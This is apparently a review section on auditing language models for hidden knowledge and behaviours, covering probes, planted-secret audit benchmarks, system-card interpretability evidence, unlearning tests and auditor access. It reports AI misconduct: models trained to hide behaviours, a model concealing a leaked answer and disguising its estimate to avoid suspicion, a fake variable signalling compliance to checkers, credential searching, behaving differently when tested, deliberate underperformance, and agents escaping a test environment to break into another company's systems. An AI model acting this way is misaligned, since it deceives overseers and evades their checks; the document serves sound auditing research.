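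Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that such cues can account for a probe's success. They asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. A baseline that used only ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, matched or beat the probes. The models' incorrect conclusions were often fragments, so the cues were probably stronger there than among short names of people and companies. A classifier trained on the answer text alone would show how much of the 40% gap such cues explain.

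Villuri and colleagues also showed that a model's output can contain more knowledge than its answers suggest. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, and since half of the conclusions were valid, its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures that were not in the probe's training data. But the margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887 and without any training.

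The margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones well, but they were all too high. Suppose they are 5 and 6 for two valid conclusions and 3 and 4 for two invalid ones. The model says "yes" to all four because their margins are above 0, but a threshold of 4.5 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Fitting one threshold on other argument structures raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. In versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.010 and 0.008 higher than the margin's.

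Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This conclusion is convincing for their task, but it does not explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score for a question leaves *K* unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues' third external score is also similar to the margin, and the probe still outperformed it. An auditor should still compare any probe with the margin before reporting hidden knowledge, since the margin can be computed without access to activations.

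A high probe score is also not always evidence of knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the conclusions alone, its AUROC was still 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. They avoided this problem in a second task by using wrong answers that were correct for other examples. The model had to verify where an ant ended up after several moves on a grid, and the wrong positions were the right ones for other paths. On paths of four to six moves, both the margin (0.538) and the probe (0.581) were close to chance, so the comparison does not always find hidden knowledge.

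### Facts that appear only in the right context

Researchers can also detect unstated knowledge without looking at activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact directly and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis).

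GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this measure, but they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they answered without writing out intermediate reasoning. Reasoning let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It then passes at least one of two 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time and all four 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, a gap of 33 points even though the tests are equally hard. The tests for a real fact are not independent, so the definitions probably add less than this. There is also separate evidence of a recall problem, because the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct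 ones when they had to produce the answer, but equally well on both when they only had to recognise it in a list.

For an auditor, changing the context may therefore reveal a fact more cheaply than a probe can.

### Secrets that researchers planted

When a probe and a model's answer disagree about an ordinary fact, nobody can independently check what the model knows. If researchers plant the knowledge themselves, they can check an audit's findings against it. In a 2025 blind auditing game, Marks and coworkers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team cannot repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

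Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, replaced the human teams with a small language model as auditor, so they could repeat the test thousands of times. They trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word does not appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints.
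- The second obeys an extra instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but refuses to decode it for the user.
- The third gives advice that suits a user of one gender, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

Before testing any tools, the researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the first model for a hint about any word it chose, gave the second new encoded instructions, and gave the third 400 two-choice questions whose answers depend on gender. All three did much better than the original models and about as well as original models given the secret in their prompts. Without this check, a tool's failure to find a secret could mean that the model had never learned it.

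One of the tools was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation *h* from an earlier layer:

token scores = *U* · norm(*h*).

Here norm rescales the activation, and each row of *U* is the direction the model uses to score one token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. The method needs no training, but it can miss information stored in directions the output step does not use. A variant compares the activation with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The researchers also used SAEs and gave the auditor either descriptions of the most informative features or the tokens closest to those features.

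The table shows the auditor's results when the prompts asked for the secret directly. For the encoded instruction, the figure is a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. The last row shows results for the most successful of several prompting methods, which had the model continue a text instead of answering a question.

| Information for the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
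|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Logit lens | 4.1% | 21.4 | 66.2% |
| Similarity to input tokens | 2.8% | 52.2 | 57.9% |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4% | 26.3 | 87.0% |
| Tokens closest to SAE features | 2.9% | 42.5 | 60.7% |
| Best prompting method | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

Prompting did best on all three secrets. The best white-box tool was different for each secret, so an auditor who did not know what kind of secret to expect would have to try them all.

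The low scores for the secret word show a limit of any tool that reads activations, since a model can refuse a direct question without representing the word at that moment. When the prompts asked for a hint instead, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42.1% to 84.0%. Applying the same tool to the original model lowered the auditor's success to 19.4%, so the useful information came from the planted secret. However, the auditor was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have worked out "gold" from hints about Olympic victories and wedding rings without any tool.

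### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invents citations on AI safety topics, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. These behaviours are habits rather than facts, but many of the models described them when asked. The researchers then trained the models to stop disclosing them.

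The researchers trained four models for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They used two kinds of concealment training, and the stronger kind explicitly penalised the model for admitting the behaviour.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The score does not penalise wrong guesses, so it overstates how useful the agent's report would be to someone who had to act on it.

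With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, success was no better than with chat alone. The table compares the average success of the white-box tools (the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering) with that of chat alone.

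| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Change with white-box tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | less than 1 |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The hardest group was the models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. On these, no black-box or white-box tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

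### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

A tool can produce relevant evidence and still leave the agent no better off. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this.

The agent never tried the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. This explains why the helper made such a difference.

Tools could also distract the agent. One tool supplied summaries of conversations from an automated test that focused on dramatic scenarios such as sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering the target towards honesty did more harm, lowering success to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

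The last reason is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The SAE had features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which are clearly relevant to someone who knows about the cheating. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

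The evidence helped when it pointed to a subject the agent could ask about. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the version trained on documents with weaker concealment, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features related to governance and regulation, and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of the two best black-box tools for this model.

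These results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. A more capable agent might ignore the false leads and make better use of the features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Whether planted knowledge is a fair test

Planted behaviours could make white-box tools look better than they are. Training on a narrow set of examples changes a model's activations in ways that are easy to read, even on unrelated text. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and the white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The final versions were trained on ten times as much unrelated material as secret material. Concealment training also works specifically against prompting, because it trains a model not to respond to the kinds of prompt that had previously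 made it reveal the secret, and this makes the success of black-box tools more impressive.

But the tests could favour black-box tools for other reasons. The models learned to conceal information mainly in their replies to a user, so a prompt that avoids this format may also avoid the concealment. Plain text completion worked best on models that had learned from documents (86.6% with weaker concealment), probably because it led them to reproduce similar documents. A model that learned a harmful behaviour in some other way might have no such documents to reproduce.

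AuditBench's setup also put the white-box tools at a disadvantage. The agent could ask the target anything, but the logit lens, SAE and oracle tools returned results only for the same 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only when the user is an Anthropic researcher may not be active on any of those prompts, and none of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour. The SAEs had also learned their features from the original Llama model, so they might lack features for what further training added. The comparison would be fairer if the agent could choose the inputs for these tools.

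Knowledge from ordinary training differs from both kinds of planted secret. Nobody trained the models in Gekhman and colleagues' study to conceal who wrote a book, yet a model could fail in 1,000 attempts to produce a name that the probe ranked first. Prompts designed to get around a refusal would not obviously help to elicit the name. Black-box testing can also fail on planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Taylor and coworkers in which black-box testing was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

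Planted knowledge is therefore useful for calibrating a tool, but the tool's success rate depends on which models it is tested on. In AuditBench, average success across all the tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor can report results for several groups, but nobody knows which group most resembles a released model.

### Internal evidence about released models

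Developers now include evidence from a new model's internals in its system card, the report they publish on its capabilities and risks. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined SAE features with an activation verbalizer, a tool similar to an activation oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a verbalizer trained together with a second model that turns the verbalizer's description back into an activation. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, and gives more weight to ideas that recur at many positions.

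Some of the most striking cases would have looked suspicious even without interpretability tools. In one, an early version of the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database and submitted it without disclosing this. It also widened its stated margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but a careful reader of the transcript would have reached the same conclusion, because the model had already written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

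In another case, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer described the variable as a signal to potential checkers. A reader might have guessed this from its name. Anthropic did not test whether the internal reference to a checker affected what the model wrote.

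Anthropic makes a similar claim about a later model in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. It reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless for a user. This suggests that the awareness has some bearing on the action.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether tools of this kind can support such causal claims. They collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error. To find the cause of each behaviour, they edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred before and after the edit. A second language model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder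 or an SAE than with the transcript alone.

The tool outputs usually included the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards often deal with more sophisticated behaviour, which may have clearer internal representations, and with what a model believed rather than what caused its actions. They add that most case studies in system cards include no comparison with someone who read only the transcript. They recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive.

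Anthropic tested some representations in Mythos Preview by steering. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it did not have permission to use, and a feature for unsafe code was active. Steering against this feature stopped the search because the model used ordinary methods instead. Steering towards it also reduced the search, because the model refused the task more often. The feature affects behaviour, but nobody could have predicted this pattern from its label.

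The clearest example of internal evidence changing how a test was interpreted is about whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic excluded scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then looked for signs of recognition in the model's text and activations. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly in the activations alone. In transcripts of ordinary use inside the company, the verbalizer found such signs in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. A probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact rates are uncertain.

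If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results are too favourable. To check for this, Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from three related concepts, including being tested and being monitored. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated with misuse more often. Steering with random control vectors had a smaller effect or no significant effect. The original tests had therefore somewhat understated how often the model helped with misuse. Deception increased only slightly, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour remained below that of two earlier, unsteered Claude models.

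## Reporting what was found and what was not

The hardest result to report is a failure to find the knowledge the auditor was looking for. According to Barez and colleagues, it is inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a network does not encode a property. The auditor may have probed the wrong layer or token position, or used a linear probe on a non-linear encoding, as perhaps happened with the network that counted shapes. The auditor may also have had too few labelled examples to train the probe, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

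Small effects are easy to miss. Suppose a probe chooses between two equally common answers on 100 test examples. It needs 59 correct answers to do significantly better than guessing at the 0.05 level. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% will reach 59 only about a quarter of the time, so most audits of this size would miss the signal.

Some tests use too little data to detect anything. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) studied 820 versions of language models that had been altered to forget certain facts. Their test compares a model's prediction errors on the forgotten facts with its errors on similar facts it was never taught. Lower errors on the forgotten facts are a sign of leftover knowledge. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 ways to order the two kinds by error, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. After correction for testing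 up to 20 models at a time, the *p*-value had to be below about 0.0025 to count. The test therefore could not have excluded any of the 820 models, however much they remembered. With 16 untaught facts instead of four, the smallest possible *p*-value was 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the test excluded 498 models.

### Putting a number on a null result

An auditor can measure how much an audit misses by planting the same knowledge in copies of the network. The auditor varies the strength of the planted knowledge, for instance by changing how many training examples contain it, and runs the audit on every copy. The audit's detection rate is the share of these copies in which it finds the knowledge. Running the audit on copies without the planted knowledge gives the rate of false alarms.

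Suppose an audit finds planted knowledge in 80% of trials, and the auditor initially considers it equally likely that the real network has the knowledge or lacks it. The audit then finds nothing. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the knowledge is present falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 17%.

If the test gave false alarms in 10% of clean copies, the result would be 18%, so false alarms hardly matter here. The starting estimate matters much more. If the auditor had good reason to put it at 90%, perhaps because the training data contained the fact many times, the chance after the same null result would still be 64%.

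The detection rate also depends on how strong the knowledge is. The table shows how an auditor might report this, with invented detection rates and a starting estimate of 50%.

| Training examples containing the knowledge | Detection rate | Chance of presence after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 17% |
| 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 15% | 46% |

A null result from this audit would be fair evidence against strongly learned knowledge but almost no evidence against weakly learned knowledge. The auditor should also report the number of trials. If the 80% came from 16 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be 56% to 94%, and the 17% could be between about 5% and 30%. The detection rate also may not hold for knowledge that the network learned in another way, since success on AuditBench varied greatly with how the models had learned their hidden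 behaviours.

### Unlearning: removed or only suppressed?

Machine unlearning is a practical test of claims that a model lacks particular knowledge. Developers alter a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, such as personal information or dangerous technical knowledge. The model may then stop revealing this information while still storing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define a fact as removed if the model's weights would have been the same had the fact been different, apart from random variation in training. For example, a model that has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 should have the same weights it would have had if the founding year were 1949.

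One study tested for removal by briefly retraining unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others. It used facts that give no help in guessing one another, so the retraining could not have taught the tested facts. For facts from the models' original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 53%, but guessing alone gives 25%. The unlearned model would then have regained 28 of the 35 points above chance, or about 80%. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights.

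Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts researchers taught in a separate training phase than on facts from the original training. Detection rates measured on planted facts may be misleading for the same reason.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked the tests on small language models whose state was known. Kaleem taught models the birth cities of invented people, then made them forget 48 of these facts. In some models, Kaleem froze the lower layers during the forgetting, so any trace of the facts in those layers had to survive. Other models never learned the 48 facts. The models' answers did not distinguish these two groups (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), but probes and brief retraining did.

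Kaleem then applied the same tests to two standard unlearning methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to avoid the forgotten answers, and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forgotten material towards a random direction. The table gives AUROCs for comparisons with a model that never learned the facts, so 0.5 means the test found no difference. The NPO and RMU figures are for the model Qwen3-0.6B.

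| Test | Known suppression | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy gained on other forgotten facts after brief retraining | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the forgotten answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

An auditor who used only the probe would have reported that RMU had removed the facts, but retraining on some of them restored others. A probe reads activations, and the information may remain in the weights without showing up in the activations. The evidence against NPO is weaker. With 48 facts in each group, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, and Kaleem ran the retraining test on only one model that had never learned the facts.

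The last row shows that the unlearned models gave the correct city a lower probability than a model not trained on any information about the person. This warning sign is useful because checking for it requires only output probabilities and a reference model, but it does not show whether the fact remains. The model still carries information about the answer if only the correct city has become less likely, whereas it may just have learned to avoid the subject if every city has become less likely for those people.

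Kaleem presents this as the same effect that Yang and Yeung found, but theirs runs in the opposite direction. Their models seemed to have forgotten facts adequately when tested on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the models had lower errors on those facts than a model that had never learned them, which means they still retained some information. An auditor should therefore test new wordings and investigate a large difference in either direction.

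Patching can show how deeply the forgetting goes. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copied activations from an unlearned model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much less probable the fact became. They did the same with a model trained without the fact. The score for a layer is

erasure = (drop with the unlearned model's activation) / (drop with the untaught model's activation),

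limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the two drops are 0.5 and 2, the score is 0.25, so the original model can still read most of the information from the unlearned model's activation. The overall score gives more weight to layers where the untaught model causes a larger drop.

This score separated 30 models trained with the facts from 30 trained without them, with an AUROC of 0.971. The best measure based on outputs alone reached 0.947. None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning, so the comparison does not show how well the score recognises suppression. The score also measures what the original model can decode, which the unlearned model might not use.

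Even a model retrained without the data may not be a reliable baseline. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) found that most of 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers only suppressed the information. But they could also restore much of that information in networks retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because the general features learned in pretraining remained. Recovered information is therefore not always left over from the deleted data. A model may also be part of a larger system that can look the fact up. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests of the model alone cannot establish that the fact has been removed from such a system.

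Yang and Yeung address these difficulties by allowing a third verdict, "uncertified", alongside pass and fail. Of the 322 models that passed their stronger test, only 28% were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts. They also applied a set of fixed pass marks to clean retrained models, which really did lack the knowledge, and only 1 in 45 met all of them.

### What to state for a positive finding

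Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well importance scores match the measured effects of interventions.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the finding explains.
- Stability is whether the finding survives changes such as a new random seed or a paraphrased input.
- Causal validity is whether the representation is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
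- Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people predict or correct the network.

The table matches these dimensions and the steps of the accompanying protocol to the details a reader needs to judge a finding.

| Item | What the auditor should state | Place in Barez and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the concept is decodable or used, and for which output | Causal validity |
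| Auditing dataset | Source, size, labels, and other concepts that correlate with the target | Partly in the step that defines the scope |
| Layers searched | Every layer, position and kind of probe, including those that found nothing | Partly in the step that defines the scope |
| Controls | Results for random weights, random labels and random directions | The step that sets baselines |
| Effect size | Change in the output, its uncertainty, and the change from a reference intervention | Attribution faithfulness and causal validity |
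| Replication | Results with other seeds, data splits and wordings | Stability |

The number of layers searched belongs in the report because searching many layers produces false discoveries, just as searching many SAE features does. If there is nothing to find and 32 layers are tested independently at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

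Completeness and human interpretability would be worth adding to the table's list. One of Barez and colleagues' completeness measures is the share of inputs on which an intervention has at least a minimum effect, which would help distinguish a shortcut that affects 5% of a network's answers from one that affects 90%. For human interpretability, they suggest measuring how much more accurately people predict the network's outputs when they have the explanation.

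Their measure of specificity means little unless the auditor lists the control behaviours. It divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and the controls. If an intervention changes the target by 2 and each control by 0.1, specificity is 95% with one control and 69% with nine.

All five dimensions apply to a finding the auditor already has. They do not measure how often a method misses knowledge that is known to be present, so an auditor who reports a null result also needs to report the method's detection rate.

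Reports of attribution maps also need to state the choices that can determine a score. Sarpong and Commey identify five: what counts as an absent input, the reference value, the path from the reference to the input, the range of altered inputs, and the rule for dividing scores inside the network. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

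### The access an outside auditor needs

Probing, patching and erasure all require white-box access. Casper and coworkers argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined this claim with experiments on three tasks, varying the access, the data and the size of the auditor's probe.

How much access to a model's internals helped depended on the task. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more data and larger probes helped more than access did. When a dishonest developer could answer a query with the model's response to a different input, an auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance. For detecting lies by four language models, access to the layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further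 layer added 0.01 or less. The AUROC was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to only the layer closest to the output, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access.

One layer may be enough to detect a familiar kind of lie, but finding nothing in one layer would not support a claim that the whole network lacks the knowledge. The lie detectors were also much worse at recognising kinds of lie not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

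Outside auditors have usually had much less access than this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. The report recommends access to source code, training data and internal test results for some questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks to do their work. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to provide "appropriate" access and time.

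A serious incident does not guarantee outside investigators better terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers did the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

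Anthropic has since pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge in September 2026 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations. One, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, with defined limits on their access. Another, Transluce, has agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than employee-level access.

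Auditors also need the freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets its staff explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Readers most need to know those conditions and limits when an audit finds nothing, because the detection rate depends on what the auditor could examine and for how long.

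To measure that rate, an outside auditor needs copies of the model with planted knowledge, and usually only the developer can train them. The auditor could ask for a mix of these and clean copies, examine them with the same access and time as for the real model, and learn which were which only after submitting the results.
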